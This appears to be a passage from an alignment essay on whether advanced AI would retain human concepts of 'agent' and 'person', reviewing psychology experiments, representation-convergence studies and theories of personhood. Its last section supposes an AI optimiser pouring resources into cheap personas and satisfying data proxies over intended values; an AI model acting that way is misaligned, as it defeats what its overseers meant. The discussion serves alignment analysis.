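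That reply gives a stronger reason to expect an AI to keep the concept "agent" than to keep "person". An AI could find it useful to treat rival AIs and companies as agents while predicting human beings with a method that is more exact or takes less computation. The theorem about translating one mind's concepts into another's gives only limited reassurance here, since it doesn't guarantee that anybody could carry out the translation.

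### Seeing agents in moving shapes

People form the concept of an agent early in life and apply it freely. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a silent film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. Only one described the film in almost entirely geometrical terms, and nearly all the others told a story about living things that chased, fought, hid and escaped.

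Infants seem to do something similar before they can talk. Researchers test this by showing an infant the same event until she loses interest, then changing it and measuring how long she looks, since infants look longer at what they don't expect. György Gergely and colleagues (1995) showed one-year-olds a circle that jumped over a barrier to reach another circle. Once the barrier was gone, the infants looked longer when the circle made the same jump than when it went straight across, even though they had seen only the jump before. Amanda Woodward (1998) showed infants in their first year a hand reaching repeatedly for one of two toys, then swapped the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand reached to the same place for the other toy than when it reached to the new place for the same toy. They didn't show this pattern when a rod replaced the hand.

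Some evidence also comes from comparing cultures. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2005) tested adults in Germany and Shuar adults in Amazonian Ecuador on moving figures that people had steered while pretending to chase, court, fight or guard. Both groups could distinguish these activities by movement alone, far better than by guessing.

So the concept of an agent isn't specific to one language or education. But everyone in these experiments had a human brain, and for creatures that evolved to notice predators and rivals, it was safer to see too many agents than too few. The students who saw a triangle as a bully were applying a shortcut that works well for animals to a cartoon, where it fails. A more capable observer might use the same shortcut more carefully or might not need it, and we can't tell which from experiments on people.

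People's judgements also suggest that "agent" and "person" are separate ideas. According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), psychologists have found that people judge minds separately on agency (how well something can plan and act) and on experience (how much it can sense and feel). In one study it reviews, participants rated every AI they saw higher than a human fetus on agency but lower on experience. In another, people rated ChatGPT higher on agency than on experience, and reading its answers to three short prompts raised both ratings.

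### Do AI models become more alike as they improve?

If capable minds converge on the same concepts, AI models should represent things more similarly as they get better. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that this happens. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. More surprisingly, they found growing similarity between models trained only on images and models trained only on text.

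Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly, and the ten whose captions the language model represented as most similar to that picture's caption. They then counted how many pictures appeared in both lists. Better language models had more overlap with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16, or fewer than two pictures in ten. With 1,024 pictures, chance alone would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with much left to explain.

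"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons for convergence among AI models' representations: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. It also notes that researchers often want AI to be like people, which could push models toward human concepts even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

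By 2026, several groups had tested the hypothesis more strictly. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger models can seem more similar by chance. Some measures rise when a model uses more numbers to represent each item, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper models have more chances of a lucky match. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions to measure how high the scores went by chance, and corrected for that. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between items.

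*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions whether vision and language models converge on similar representations. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car. In a collection of millions, a vision model will match the car with one seen from the same angle, while a language model will match its caption with one about the same make. When the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between vision and language models' nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The overlap between vision and language held steady, however, when the comparison used the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the ten nearest items. Among 55 language models, the strongest recent ones no longer became more similar to vision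 models as their scores on reasoning benchmarks improved.

The latest study moderates both criticisms. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the ten nearest items are closer together in a larger collection, so Koepke and colleagues were testing finer distinctions, which explains at least part of the fall. Shi and colleagues also found that correcting a best match over all layers can itself remove a trend. When they compared the middle layers, or the last ones, overall similarity still rose with the size of the language model. They consider it an open question whether models are converging overall.

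*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates agreement about relations from agreement about distances. It tests relations across the whole collection by linking all the items into the shortest possible tree. But Shi and colleagues calculated that about 88 per cent of the links two models share connect nearest neighbours, so the tree adds little to the earlier measure.

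Similarity therefore rises with capability for broad categories, at least among older models. Vision and language models still differ greatly on fine distinctions, and recent gains in reasoning have done little to reduce these differences. An AI that shared our broad categories would distinguish people from cars as reliably as we do. It might still disagree with us about whether a copy of someone is the same person, a fine distinction that few photographs or captions bear on.

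The similarity that does exist need not come from the world. People chose the photographs and wrote the captions and text, and Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping internet data would make agreement on broad categories expected. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models with random weights were more alike than trained ones. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared designs and data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that even real convergence on a statistical model of the data wouldn't establish that a single reality lies behind it.

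Language models are weak evidence that "agent" is a natural abstraction. Human writing is full of people who want things, so a model trained to predict it will learn the concept whether or not a mind without human teachers would. A better test would train models on data without human descriptions, such as raw recordings of animals or simulated worlds containing both creatures and machinery, and then look for a representation that separates creatures from machinery. The data would have to include actions and their effects, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied convergence in models of that kind.

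### How current models represent people

Two studies from 2026 directly examine concepts close to "agent" and "person". In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) used 766 nouns and verbs from eight stories told in Mandarin. Twenty people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated each word on ten dimensions, including space, time, emotion, animacy (roughly, how alive something is) and how social it is. The researchers had also recorded the brain activity of the storyteller and 22 listeners, and tested how well each set of ratings explained the match between the storyteller's activity and a listener's.

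Ratings from people and ratings from models both explained some of the match, and larger models were closer to people. The largest differences were in animacy, emotion and socialness, the dimensions most closely tied to agents and persons. This is some evidence against the view that these concepts are among the easiest for any mind to find. But the differences may arise only because models learn about social life from text rather than by living among people. All five models are old by late-2026 standards, so the gap may have narrowed since.

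Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, searched four small models for the parts that handle animacy. They used pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". The first should end with a person, such as a doctor, and the second with a thing, such as a light. The models got both sentences right in 45 to 50 per cent of pairs, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

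Punzo and colleagues then took the sentences the models had handled correctly and copied activity from the first sentence of a pair into the second, one connection at a time, to see which connections changed the answer. In the Qwen 3 model, 1.74 per cent of the connections were enough to reproduce 85 per cent of the effect. In the other three models, it took between 7 and 13 per cent. Random sets of connections of the same size had almost no effect, so the connections the researchers identified do affect the model's choice of words, which a probe alone cannot show.

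But the connections were spread from the first layer to the late ones, and they worked only partly on other tests of animacy. At least in these models, a developer would not find a single switch for "person" to attach a rule to. The test also contrasts people who act deliberately with things like storms, so it can't separate "agent" from "person". Sentences about companies, wolves or robots might separate the two.

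### Copies, mergers and corporations

"Agent" is mainly a concept for prediction, while people also use "person" to decide who owns a house, who broke a promise, who gets a vote and whom it would be wrong to hurt. One concept can serve all these purposes because certain features nearly always go together in human beings. Each has one body, one continuous memory and one set of plans, can suffer, and can be found and held responsible, but technology and law can separate these features.

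| Case | Memory | Who decides | Can it suffer? | Can others hold it responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | One continuous line | One person | Yes | Yes |
| Two copies of one adult | Shared until the copying, then separate | Two | Presumably both | Unclear which answers for the past |
| Upload (a mind run on a computer) | One line, but others can pause or restore it | One, until someone copies it | Disputed | Only if it can't move elsewhere |
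| Two minds merged into one | Two lines that join | One, after the merger | Presumably, if either could | Unclear whether it inherits both sets of debts |
| Corporation | Files and staff | Many people, by rules | No, though its members can | Yes |
| AI persona | A chat history | The same model, for millions of users at once | Disputed | Difficult |

Suppose Ann owes Bob £1,000 and somebody makes a perfect copy of her. Both women remember borrowing the money. If both owe it, Bob can collect £2,000, and if neither does, copying is a way to escape debts. A court could split the debt or assign it to the woman with the original body, but it would find no reason for either choice in the women's memories. Parfit's view of identity fits this case well, because we can know everything about how each woman came to be and still have to decide which of them owes the money.

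"Agent" still applies much better than "person" after Ann is copied. Each Ann chooses actions to bring about her goals, and Bob can predict both in the usual way. He may even find it easier, since what he learns about one is evidence about the other. If the copies always make the same choices, though, he could reasonably treat them as one agent with two bodies. "Agent" also fits a corporation better than "person" does, while the reverse is true of a newborn baby, who can suffer but plans very little.

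AI personas also raise the question of what counts as part of the persona. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes the persona a user becomes attached to as a particular language model together with the history of their conversations. Neither is enough alone, because a new model may respond very differently to the same history. Some people who consider themselves in a relationship with a persona therefore experience the withdrawal of an old model as something like a death. A court assigning blame would draw the boundary differently, and might include the persona's money, its registration and the computer program that runs it.

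### Personhood as a bundle of obligations

Leibo and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for the property that makes something a person. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society gives to anything it can identify and address, and that it can grant separately. Nobody has to believe that a ship or a river is conscious to give it responsibilities or rights. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage, because its owners may be impossible to reach. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, partly because local Māori regard it as an ancestor.

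Leibo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and outlives its owner. If it causes harm, there is no one to sue, so it may be useful to register it as a legal person whose money a court can seize. It might then have the right to sign contracts but not to vote. The main difficulty is that an AI under sanction could copy itself and start again with a clean record. They describe two ways to prevent this. A society could give every AI a permanent identity that it can't transfer, or define each AI by its relationships, so that a copy inherits the reputation of whoever made it. The two systems would count the same machines differently, and Leibo and colleagues think neither count would be mistaken.

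Leibo and colleagues oppose accounts that tie personhood to consciousness or rationality. If suffering is what matters, whether an AI deserves protection depends on whether it can suffer, however useful or inconvenient the answer is. Leibo and colleagues object that such accounts force an all-or-nothing choice and fail for the river, which can't feel or reason. A defender could reply that the river is a person only in law, as a company is, and that nobody wrongs the river itself by polluting it. Leibo and colleagues resist this reply because they regard moral and legal personhood as two forms of the same thing, the first based on unwritten norms and the second on written ones.

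Leibo and colleagues' view has more trouble with past exclusions. They mention that Aristotle didn't count women or slaves as able to take part in the moral and political life of the city. Most people would say he was wrong about them, not just that his society had a different arrangement. Leibo and colleagues can criticise the arrangement for its harmful effects or by the standards of other norms. But they first have to decide whose harm counts, and the most obvious reason to count the slaves is that they could suffer. Their account seems better for deciding which AIs can sign contracts than which ones it would be cruel to delete.

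The two kinds of account lead to different forecasts. If personhood is a status that societies confer, a very capable AI could learn who counts as a person the way it learns what counts as money, by observing how people behave. It would need the concept for as long as it had to deal with those people, but it would have no reason to expect every society to give the same answer. Leibo and colleagues quote the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who called the Western idea of a person as a separate, self-contained individual "a rather peculiar idea within the context of the world's cultures". An AI with enough influence could also change who has the status by changing the society. If personhood instead depends on the capacity to suffer, the AI could be right or wrong about who is a person regardless of what the society thinks, though it might learn which creatures can suffer without caring about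 them.

### Why a concept can fail where an optimiser pushes

An AI that keeps our concept of a person, and cares about persons, could still go badly wrong. It would have learned the concept from cases in which the usual features of a person occur together, so it doesn't matter which of those features its concept depends on as long as it deals with ordinary people. But a powerful optimiser searches for the easiest way to achieve its goals, and the things that are easiest to produce and still fit its concept of a person are likely to be unlike ordinary people.

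Suppose an AI has $1 million a year to support as many contented persons as it can. Supporting an ordinary human costs $10,000 a year, and the AI is 99 per cent sure that each one is a person. Running a very simple persona that keeps reporting that it is content costs $1 a year, and the AI thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that such a persona is a person.

| How the AI spends the money | Number supported | Expected number of persons |
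|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human beings | 100 | 99 |
| Simple personas | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The AI will put all its resources into personas, although it agrees with us about every human being it has met and strongly doubts that the personas are persons. It would prefer the human beings only if it thought each persona had less than about a one in ten thousand chance of being a person. If a better AI needed only a tenth of the resources for each persona, that threshold would be ten times lower. So a small disagreement about borderline cases of a concept can matter more as capability grows, even if the concept doesn't change.

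Mount Everest has the same weakness. Its summit is the same under every sensible boundary, but an owner paid for each square kilometre of Everest would argue for the widest boundary they could defend. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth raises a related problem about training. Any data developers collect about what people want is only a stand-in for what they want, and a system that models the data closely enough will learn to satisfy the stand-in. He thinks a system might use its concept of human values instead if the data were good enough to suggest that concept but too noisy to reveal how the developers had collected it. He admits that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions.

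The concept of an agent can fail in the same way when a rule depends on counting agents. A bank may require two people to approve every large payment because two people seldom make the same mistake or share the same motive for theft. If two copies of one AI approve the payment, they may well be two agents, but the second approval adds almost no protection against error or theft.

A cautious designer could tell an AI to treat something as a person if it qualifies under any reasonable version of the concept, and to ask people before doing anything on which the versions disagree. That would protect uploads and copies from an AI that would benefit from excluding them. But it would also give power to anyone who could easily create things that might be persons. For example, someone who wanted to keep a power station open could run a million simple personas on its electricity, and the AI would have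 to ask people before shutting it down.
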